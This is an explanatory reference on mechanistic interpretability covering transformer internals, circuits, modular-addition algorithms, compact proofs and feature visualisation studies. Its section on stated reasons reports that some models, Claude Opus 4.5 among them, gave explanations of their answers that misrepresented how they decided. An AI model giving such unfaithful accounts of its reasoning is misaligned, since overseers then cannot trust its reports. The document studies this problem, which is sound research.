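# Human-understandable explanations of neural networks: what they can show, where they stop, and how they are judged

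## What does it mean to explain a neural network in human terms?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that chains together a very large number of small arithmetic steps. These networks sort photographs, predict the shapes of proteins and, in the form of large language models, write text and computer code. Developers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but nobody writes down the rules it follows. The training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, of which a language model can have billions or even trillions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, these numbers start out random, and training then repeats the same cycle trillions of times: the model predicts the next word of some text, and an algorithm nudges the numbers towards values that would have made the right word a little more likely.

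Anyone who has a neural network's files can read every number in them and still have no idea how the network gets its answers. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain this. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies what happens inside the network between input and output, and looks for accounts that a person can follow.

### Neurons, weights and activations

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which is only loosely related to the biological kind. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

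Suppose a neuron has three inputs, with weights 0.6, −0.4 and 1.0, and a bias of 0.1. On the inputs 1, 2 and 0.5 the sum is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 + 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4

and the neuron outputs 0.4. If the second input rises from 2 to 4, the sum falls to −0.4 and the neuron outputs 0. This output is the neuron's activation. Training fixes the weights and the bias, which then stay the same whatever comes in, while the activation changes from input to input.

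A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs, each with its own weights, and a deep network feeds the outputs of one layer into the next. Stacking layers is useful because of the nonlinear function, without which any number of layers would be equivalent to a single round of weighted sums.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in detail. Text enters as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. From then on every position in the text has its own running list, the residual stream, and each component of the network reads from this list and adds something to it. If h stands for the stream as it arrives at a layer, the layer does two things in order:

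h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

(The formula leaves out a step that rescales the numbers.) Components only add to the stream, so at any point it equals the original embedding plus everything added so far. This lets researchers separate out what one component contributed.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can look at. All three are short lists of numbers. The better the query matches a key, the more of that position's value the head adds to the current one. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. Attention can match the second "Aunt" to the first mention and bring "Sally" forward as the likely next word. This takes two layers, as *On the Emergence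 of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. An early head adds information about the preceding word, "Aunt", to the position of "Sally". A later head, at the second "Aunt", matches on that information. Researchers call the combination an induction head.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) consists of neurons like the one above. It works on one position at a time, computing W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of biases, and σ is the nonlinear function. W₁ usually maps the stream to many more neurons than the stream has entries, and W₂ writes the result back to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token that could come next.

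### Features, circuits and interventions

Neurons and heads are easy to point to in the code, but explaining a network also requires words for what those parts do. Much of the current vocabulary goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about finding meaningful algorithms in the connections between neurons.

A *feature* is a property of the input or task that the network represents internally, usually as a neuron or as a direction in activation space, which is a particular pattern across many activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls features hypotheses about the variables a model uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word both for the pattern inside the model and for the thing in the world that the pattern stands for. Someone who reports that a model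 has a Golden Gate Bridge feature is therefore making two claims, either of which could be false. The first is that some internal pattern plays a role in the model's computation, and the second is that this role has to do with the bridge.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components said to carry out one behaviour. A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so any single label for it is misleading. The usual proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions.

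An *intervention* is a deliberate change inside a network, made to see how it affects the output. Researchers can remove a component's contribution (ablation) or copy an activation from one run into another (activation patching). They need such tests because a neuron may be active whenever a quotation mark appears even though nothing later in the network uses that neuron's activity.

### One behaviour at three levels

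A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) worked out how a small transformer chooses the correct closing mark.

A code-level description of the behaviour is the network's full arithmetic, meaning the architecture and all the weights, which anyone can run on a line of Python. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that a complete trace of such a run amounts to a formal proof that this input yields this output. The description is exact, but strings and quotation marks appear nowhere in the arithmetic, and each new line of Python needs a new trace.

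At the level of activations, we record the numbers the network computes as it runs. At the opening token, entry 985 of the residual stream is positive whether the string opens with a double or a single mark, while entry 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, head 82 in layer 10 attends to the opening token. A full record would also list all the other entries and heads, and it would not show that these are the ones to look at.

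In human terms, the network first records where a string opened and, separately, which kind of quotation mark opened it. Later, an attention head uses the first record to find that position and copies the quote type forward, which makes the matching quotation mark a more likely output. With this explanation, a person can predict what the model will do with untested strings and knows which part to damage to disrupt its tracking of the quote type.

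Gao and colleagues arrived at this account by freezing as many components as they could at their average values while the model still did the task. The 12 nodes (neurons and individual channels of the stream or of a head) and 9 connections that remained were enough to close strings almost perfectly. Across their tasks, removing only the few components in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance.

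This is about as clean a case as exists, partly because the team had trained the model with the great majority of its weights forced to zero, which left each neuron with few connections to untangle. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is not zero. They also chose this task partly because it looked simple, and then spent roughly a working day on the one circuit. In ordinary models with the same overall prediction error, the circuits for such tasks were around 16 times larger.

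*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) gives another indication of how far apart the levels are. The researchers set individual weights in a sparse model of this kind to zero, one at a time, and noted where in a body of text the predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules describing those places, and the researchers tested the best rule for each weight on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small language model trained in the ordinary way. Even a rule that passes describes only *when* a weight matters, not what it contributes.

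### Mechanisms, justifications and stated reasons

People use "explanation" to mean at least two things besides an account of the internal mechanism, and mixing these meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

One kind of explanation justifies a single output by identifying which parts of the input led to it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" with the mechanistic one, "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" Well-known tools for explaining single decisions include saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of the input, and LIME, which varies the input slightly and fits a simple linear model around that one case. SHAP uses game theory to divide credit among the inputs. Given the Python string, a tool like this would probably highlight the opening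 quotation mark. That would be correct and somewhat useful to a person checking the output, but it wouldn't show how the network got from the mark to the answer. These tools may also be unreliable. Barez and colleagues note that different methods can disagree substantially about the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters.

A second kind of explanation is the reasons a model states in words. A chatbot asked why it typed a double quotation mark will most likely reply that Python strings must close the way they open. That is true of Python, but a model could have learned to say it from any programming manual, so it may not describe how the model chose the mark. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has asked whether a model's written steps are the ones it actually took or "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion". Stated reasons can still help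 predict behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a second model predict what the first will do on a related question. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that were otherwise wrong. Some explanations were badly misleading, though. In a dilemma about pedestrians, one model went against its own stated reasons and swerved once the experimenters had swapped the pedestrians' genders, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question. Even when stated reasons help predict what a model will do, they may not describe its computation.

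This reference is about accounts of the internal mechanism.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic explanation more strictly than most. They count an explanation as mechanistic if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

*Model-level* means that the explanation concerns the network itself. A chatbot is a larger system that also includes a rule for picking tokens from the network's scores and perhaps a search tool, so "it got the date right because it looked it up" explains the system rather than the network. The two authors admit that this restriction has a drawback, because people deal with whole systems, and an account of the network alone may not go far towards explaining a complicated one.

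An explanation is *ontic* if the things it mentions really exist in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a non-ontic explanation in which a pen falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation has a cause and a sequence of steps, but the aether doesn't exist. Similarly, an explanation of a network should mention a "quote detector" only if something in the network detects quotes.

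A *causal-mechanistic* explanation goes step by step from cause to result without gaps. One can explain why a heated metal rod gets longer by citing the law that metals expand with heat, but that leaves out the mechanism, which is that the atoms vibrate harder and so sit farther apart. Correlations also fall short. Ice cream sales go up on days with shark attacks, but neither causes the other.

An explanation is *falsifiable* if it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Gao and colleagues give an example from a second circuit, which determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and lead the model to leave off a bracket. The full model made that mistake,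 and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

An explanation can have the right form without being true of the network, so faithful explanations need to be distinguished from merely plausible ones. A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its output, while a plausible one sounds reasonable to people. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) traces this distinction to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness through the model's intermediate steps, because matching its outputs isn't enough. For example, one person may work out 12 × 15 by long multiplication and another by adding 120 and 60. A description of the first method predicts the second person's answer but is wrong about how they got it. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, the explanation is run as an algorithm on inputs from a chosen range and gives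 a set of values for each layer. It is faithful over that range to the extent that those values match the model's own activations.

The risk is practical. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), describes how two groups studied the same algorithmic task and produced explanations of the same model that both looked valid. The explanations proposed contradictory mechanisms, so at most one can be faithful.

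Researchers disagree about whether there is always a single correct explanation to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network that copes well with new inputs contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour, since its success would be a miracle if its internal structure corresponded to nothing real. Williams and colleagues doubt that networks have one true decomposition. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these levels is the real one; which is best depends on what the researcher wants to do. The argument from miracles seems to give some reason to expect real structure inside a successful network, but it is harder to see how it could show that only one description fits. The string circuit can be described as two marks and a copying step or as nine particular weights, and both descriptions pass the same ablation tests.

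## Why is it not enough to have the code and the activations?

Researchers can record every weight and activation in a neural network. Simon, Kunin and colleagues point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that few other fast-moving sciences have such complete access to what they study. They think a theory of these networks is hard to develop because the networks are complex, not because their workings are hidden.

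The code and activations are enough for some purposes, but a network usually has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing gave no reason to expect this. Researchers who studied the inside of the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

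### What the files leave out

Kästner and Crook argue that researchers need to explain the structure a network learns in training, rather than the architecture its programmers chose, and should study that structure much as biologists study an organism.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes three things a person might know about a program: its algorithm, how the code carries out that algorithm, and what happened on a particular run. A neural network's files give access to the code and to any run, but not to the algorithm. The neuroscientist David Marr made a similar distinction in *Vision* (1982) between the task a system performs, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. People often know a neural network's task and always have its parts, but they don't know the representations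 and steps in between.

There may not always be a short account of those steps. In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording observe that a short program can specify a network and how to train it, while the trained network contains millions of weights that encode detail about the world. They doubt that those weights can be compressed much, and suggest understanding the network through its architecture, training objective and learning rule instead. They may be right about a network that has absorbed millions of facts, but not about every network, as a very small one shows.

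### A network that adds, as code and as activations

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113. This is clock arithmetic with 113 hours. After 112 comes 0, so 50 + 70 gives 7 instead of 120. The network receives two numbers and an equals sign, and produces a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Its answer is the number with the highest score.

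The main network has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons, and its residual stream has 128 entries. Those dimensions give it about 227,000 weights and biases, more than half of them in the MLP. The equations that combine them fit on six lines.

The network has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so a laptop can run them all and record every output in a table. The team trained the network on 30% of these pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too, so it must have done more than memorize the training examples. Neither the equations nor the table shows what it learned.

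A record of the MLP's activations on every input contains about 6.5 million numbers. Nanda and colleagues plotted each neuron's activations on a grid, with the first input number, a, on one axis and the second, b, on the other, and saw regular ripples. The first neuron they plotted has frequency 42, so its wave completes 42 cycles over the 113 possible values of an input. One attention head has ripples of frequency 35. They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the embedding made significant use of six, and the later parts of the network used just five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

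This regularity is very unlikely to be chance. But a person could know all of this and still not know why a network that adds whole numbers contains so many wave patterns.

### From waves to an algorithm

Waves help because clock arithmetic goes round in a circle. Choose a frequency k and let w = 2πk/113. The network's embedding places the number a at the angle wa on a circle, by storing the point's two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). To add two numbers it needs to add their angles, but it has only the coordinates. School trigonometry supplies the missing step:

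cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This requires multiplying something that depends on a by something that depends on b. According to Nanda and colleagues, the attention heads and the MLP each do part of this multiplication. A head multiplies the value it copies by an attention weight, and in this network both depend on the inputs. Two of the four heads seemed to compute such products, each at a single frequency, while the other two mainly amplified the signal.

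The network then has to compare the result with each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The numbers cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same whatever the input, so the network can store them in its output weights, and this last step is an ordinary weighted sum. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, that happens only if a+b−c is a multiple of 113, which makes c the right answer. The score for c adds up such cosines over the five frequencies:

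score(c) = α₁cos(w₁(a+b−c)) + … + α₅cos(w₅(a+b−c))

Here each α is a fixed strength. For a check with small numbers, set every α to 1 and add 50 and 70.

| Candidate c | a+b−c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 113 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 112 | 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 104 | 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

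With frequency 14 alone, 112 would score almost as high as the correct answer, and a little noise could put it ahead. Frequency 35 rules out 112 but barely lowers the score of 104. Frequency 52 lowers that score much more. No wrong answer scores higher than 104, and the correct answer beats it by a wide margin.

### What the explanation makes possible

The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested it by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores significantly raised the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the explanation also identified parts of the network that did slight harm.

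Early in training, the network memorised its training pairs but did badly on all others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it quite suddenly learned to handle new pairs, a phenomenon known as grokking. Using the explanation, Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier stages of training and measured how well the network did with only its five final frequencies, and found that this measure began to improve long before the jump. The adding mechanism had formed gradually between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, and the jump came as the network lost what it had memorised. The raw numbers needed to see this had been available throughout, but without the explanation nobody could have known which ones to combine. Even with it, the team could not predict when a jump like this would come.

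For this network, the three levels of description compare roughly like this:

| Aim | Code and weights | Recorded activations | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict an output exactly | Run the network | Look it up, if someone recorded that input | Close, but not exact |
| Predict untried cases | Run them one at a time | Assume that the pattern continues | Apply the rule, even to a damaged network |
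| Find a fault | Compare outputs with correct answers | Look for unusual numbers | Work out where the method is weak |
| Repair it | Retrain | Alter activations and see what happens | Remove whatever the method does not need |
| Tell someone else | 227,000 numbers | 6.5 million numbers | Five frequencies and some trigonometry |

The explanation is less exact than the code or the activations. For example, 79 of the 512 neurons do not fit a single-frequency description well. Its advantage in predicting untried cases is also smaller here than usual, because anyone can run the network on all 12,769 inputs. It is more useful for predicting the effects of changes to the network, because there are too many possible changes to try them all.

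### The Clock and the Pizza

Other networks solve the same problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked with addition modulo 59 and named the algorithm described above "the Clock". They also trained transformers whose attention weights were all equal and fixed, so attention could not multiply anything. These networks also learned to add perfectly.

According to Zhong and colleagues, these networks average the two points on the circle. The horizontal coordinate of the midpoint is

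(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

and the vertical one is the same with a sine in the last place. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. The lines for different answers cut the disc into slices, which gives the Pizza algorithm its name. To get from half the angle to the whole angle, the network can use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Neurons with the ReLU function can produce absolute values easily, so nothing has to be multiplied. The score for c, at one frequency, comes out as

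|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock's score times an extra factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. If they lie almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is near the centre, the factor is near zero and the signal almost disappears. The explanation therefore predicts errors on these pairs. Zhong and colleagues tested this by leaving a Pizza network with only one of its circles. Overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, because pairs opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A Clock network with three circles stayed at 100%.

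However, most of the networks fitted neither description. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments arranged the numbers in circles, and for transformers with two to four layers the share was between about 6% and 12%. Many of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. So even on a problem this simple, an explanation of one network may not apply to another.

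### Later corrections

Some of this variety may be superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock, the Pizza and the solutions of simpler networks without attention are all versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. That theorem lets us identify any whole number from 0 to 90 by its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In a similar but looser way, each frequency in a network narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the correct answer belongs to every group. In the example above, frequency 14 leaves 7, 112 and 104 as candidates, and other frequencies eliminate the wrong ones. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the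 logarithm of the modulus, and they found this pattern in networks trained on moduli of very different sizes.

Several of the same researchers challenged the Clock in a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and looked at each group's inputs as a whole. In both networks the inputs formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance, so the supposed Clock looked like a Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Their mathematical argument assumes an idealised neuron that adds one wave in *a* to one wave in *b*, although they and McCracken and colleagues checked that assumption on many networks.

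Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the early explanations also left out how the MLP turns its input waves into the required output waves. Earlier teams had only confirmed that it does. Yip and colleagues found that in Pizza-type networks, the neurons together approximate an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and the rectangles add up to roughly cos(w(a+b−c)).

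*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a compatible account of a simpler network, which has no attention and adds modulo 23. Each neuron gives a noisy signal at a single frequency. The neurons' waves have evenly spread starting points, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds up their outputs, and the correct answer is selected by something like a majority vote.

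In 2023 Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm. Their final formula has held up well, and later accounts still describe the network as adding up cosines that peak at the right answer. Their account of how the network computes those cosines, in which attention does part of the multiplying, looks much less secure. The network is tiny by current standards and all these teams could read every weight and activation, but it still took years to find out what was missing. It seems that an explanation can fit the data well and be supported by successful ablations, yet leave an important step unexplained.

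### Compact proofs

One stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps to prove anything about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove statements of the form "this network is right on at least X% of inputs". Running the network on every input proves the highest possible X and requires no understanding of how the network works, but it soon takes too much computation to be practical. Someone who does understand the network should be able to write a proof that skips many cases, as long as the proof assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

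Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. Each network had one attention head and no MLP. The head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Its attention to a number grows about 3.4-fold for each increase of 1 in that number. The team wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees, and ran them on all 151 networks.

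| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Use the division of the network into separate paths | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The middle strategy uses the fact that attention averages the values it copies. If the network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in them, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that mix them, so the proof has to check only the simple ones. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

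The shortest proofs also replace parts of the network with simplified versions. For example, they treat attention to a number as if it depended only on the number's size. This is only nearly true, so the proof must allow for the difference. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that were closer to the simplification. The guarantee from a compact proof can therefore serve as a rough measure of how faithful the simplification is to the network.

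These networks were right more than 99.9% of the time, so a guarantee of 70% is far below their actual accuracy. The gap comes from small errors that the explanation does not cover. In the real network these errors mostly don't add up, but the guarantee has to hold even if they all push in the worst direction, and this worst-case error multiplies as one part of the network feeds into the next. With some simplifications the guarantee fell to practically zero. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small. If they are right, this will be a serious obstacle in networks with many layers.

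Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to judge between rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. They could not get a useful accuracy guarantee from either of two earlier teams' explanations. Their own explanation, which draws on both, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The proof ran three times as fast as trying every input.

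That saving is modest, and the explanation evidently falls short for many of the networks. Failing to find a good proof is also weak evidence against the older explanations, since a better proof might exist. But the method has a major strength in that a false explanation can make the guarantee uselessly low but not wrong, because Wu and colleagues required their checking program to give a valid guarantee for any explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the method works for any causal-mechanistic explanation, however it was found, and that it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

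The main limitation is that somebody has to formally define what counts as a correct answer. This is trivial when the task is finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody knows how to do it when the task is giving a helpful reply to a medical question.

### Turning networks into programs

Some researchers would like to go beyond checking an explanation and replace the network with a program that people can read. Gross and colleagues mention work by Michaud and colleagues that does this automatically for very small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Other attempts have been partial and done by hand. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of their network's 512 neurons with short formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. Wu and colleagues used their explanation to build an idealised version of each network, and then put a limit on how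 far the real one could stray from it. (Researchers also go in the opposite direction and compile known programs into networks, to test their methods on cases where they know the answer.)

Suppose that someone extracted a complete program from the network that adds modulo 113. It might look like this:

```
for c in range(113):
    score[c] = sum(cos(2*pi*k*(a+b-c)/113)
                   for k in [14, 35, 41, 42, 52])
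answer = the c with the highest score
```

A much shorter program gives the same answers:

```
answer = (a + b) % 113
```

The one-line program correctly describes the task and is far easier to read, but it is useless as an account of the network. It contains no frequencies, so nobody could use it to predict what happens when an experimenter removes frequency 35. A table with 12,769 rows would also be a program anyone can read, and it would explain even less. Yip and colleagues make a similar complaint about how Zhong and colleagues described the MLP. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed what the MLP does by going through every input, which in effect lists its behaviour without compressing it.

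The cosine program is much better, but it also has gaps. It adds a and b directly, while the network has to work with points on a circle, and the published explanations disagree about how the network does this step. A reader who has forgotten trigonometry could also run every line and still not see why the right answer gets the highest score.

A reader therefore understands a network from readable code only if the code follows the network's own steps and the reader can work out what would happen if one of them changed.

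## What do pictures and examples of a neuron's preferred inputs show?

The networks that add numbers are small enough for one team to study every part. A network that recognises photographs has many thousands of neurons, so researchers often begin with a single one and ask what makes it respond. They can build an image that activates it strongly (feature visualisation), or search a collection of real images for those that activate it most.

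Much of this work concerns convolutional networks, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. All the neurons that share a grid form a channel, so a channel can detect a pattern such as a curve wherever it appears. Researchers call either a neuron or a channel a "unit". These networks are usually trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

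### Making an image for a unit

Training changes a network's weights and leaves the images alone. Feature visualisation does the reverse. The researcher picks a unit, freezes the weights and feeds in an image of random noise. Calculus then gives the gradient, which states for each pixel how fast the unit's activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. The researcher changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, computes a new gradient for the new image, and repeats this many times. If a(x) is the activation on image x, each step of this gradient ascent is

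x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

The earlier neuron, with weights 0.6, −0.4 and 1.0 and a bias of 0.1, outputs 0.4 on the inputs 1, 2 and 0.5. While its sum is positive, its gradient equals its weights. A step with η = 0.1 changes the inputs to 1.06, 1.96 and 0.6, which raises the activation to about 0.55. For a unit deep inside a network, the gradient depends on all the layers before it and changes as the image changes.

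This simple version doesn't work well. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, compare the result to an optical illusion for networks: an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns that activates the unit strongly and means nothing to a person. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, also got images resembling noise when they adjusted pixels directly. Researchers therefore add constraints, and look for

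x* = argmax over x of [ average over t of a(t(x)) − λR(x) ]

Here t is a small random shift, rotation or resizing of the image, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Each constraint introduces an assumption by the researcher about what the unit could be detecting.

| Constraint | What the researcher does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step | Fine detail is noise (though real edges are fine detail too) |
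| Random shifts | Moves, turns or resizes the image slightly before each step | Whatever the unit detects survives small changes |
| Frequency-space parameters | Adjusts the strengths of waves that add up to the image, instead of its pixels | The image should have roughly the statistics of a photograph |
| Learned prior | Searches among images that a second network, trained on real ones, can produce | The unit prefers something that looks real |

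The frequency-space method, the subtlest of these, builds pictures from waves. Waves can make up any picture, so the method rules none out, but it changes which ones gradient ascent reaches first. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert scaled the waves so that coarse and fine ones carried equal energy, and separated the colours according to how they vary together in the training photographs. The pictures looked much better, but the researchers could not tell whether the method only sped up the search or also steered it towards different images. Their standard recipe combined the method with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and resizing by up to 5%, over 2,560 steps.

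Learned priors give the most realistic pictures, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior. Every constraint creates a milder form of this problem. Researchers chose the constraints because earlier pictures were unrecognizable, so a recognizable picture is partly evidence about the unit and partly a result of those choices.

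One picture may also show only part of what a unit responds to. For one unit, the basic method produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The three researchers then generated several images at once and rewarded them for being different from each other. Some of the new images had no eyes, and the main thing they shared was fur texture. Real photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. Rewarding difference can add irrelevant details, but it also exposed units that respond to a strange mixture of things, such as cats, foxes and cars.

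### Looking through real images

Instead of using gradient ascent, a researcher can run a large set of photographs through the network, sort them by the unit's activation and look at the top few. Because these top-activating examples are real images, the researcher doesn't have to define what a natural picture looks like.

Dataset examples can be ambiguous because things in photographs occur together. If most of the snowy scenes in a dataset contain skiers, a researcher can't tell from the top examples whether a unit detects snow or skiers. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that a constructed image can separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. But a dataset offers variety, and a researcher can also look at images that activate the unit only moderately.

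### Tests with people

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether natural images or feature visualizations better help people predict what activates a channel of the classifier Inception V1. In a typical trial, the participant saw nine images that strongly activated the channel and nine that activated it very little. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to choose the one that strongly activated the channel. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time.

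In the first experiment, with 10 participants, people were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, people scored 64% when they saw one strongly activating synthetic image and 73% when they saw one strongly activating photograph. With the full set of 18 images, the scores were 72% and 91%. Experts did no better than lay people. Scores were only slightly higher for channels hand-picked as easy to interpret than for random ones, and that difference could be due to chance.

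Participants had to judge photographs, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. Borowski and colleagues reply that these explanations are meant to help people understand how units behave on natural inputs, which seems right. A more serious limitation is that both test photographs came from the extremes of a channel's range, which makes the task about as easy as it can be. The team also admitted that they were often surprised when participants picked the correct image, and didn't know how the participants had done it.

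Predicting the effect of a change is closer to understanding a mechanism. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which Zimmermann and colleagues asked participants to predict how an intervention, such as covering part of an image, would affect a unit's activation. Synthetic images could improve the predictions but had little advantage over natural ones.

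### Right answers without understanding

Participants may sometimes succeed by elimination. Colin and colleagues describe a trial in which it was easier to see that the unit had nothing to do with monkeys than to work out what its preferred images had in common.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a second study by several of the same researchers, measured how much this matters. They replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what it detects, so participants should have been guessing. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, 62 people were still right 60.0% of the time. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens, 46 people were right 53.6% of the time. Participants in the earlier experiments therefore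 probably got some of their answers right by elimination, and how many depends on the network.

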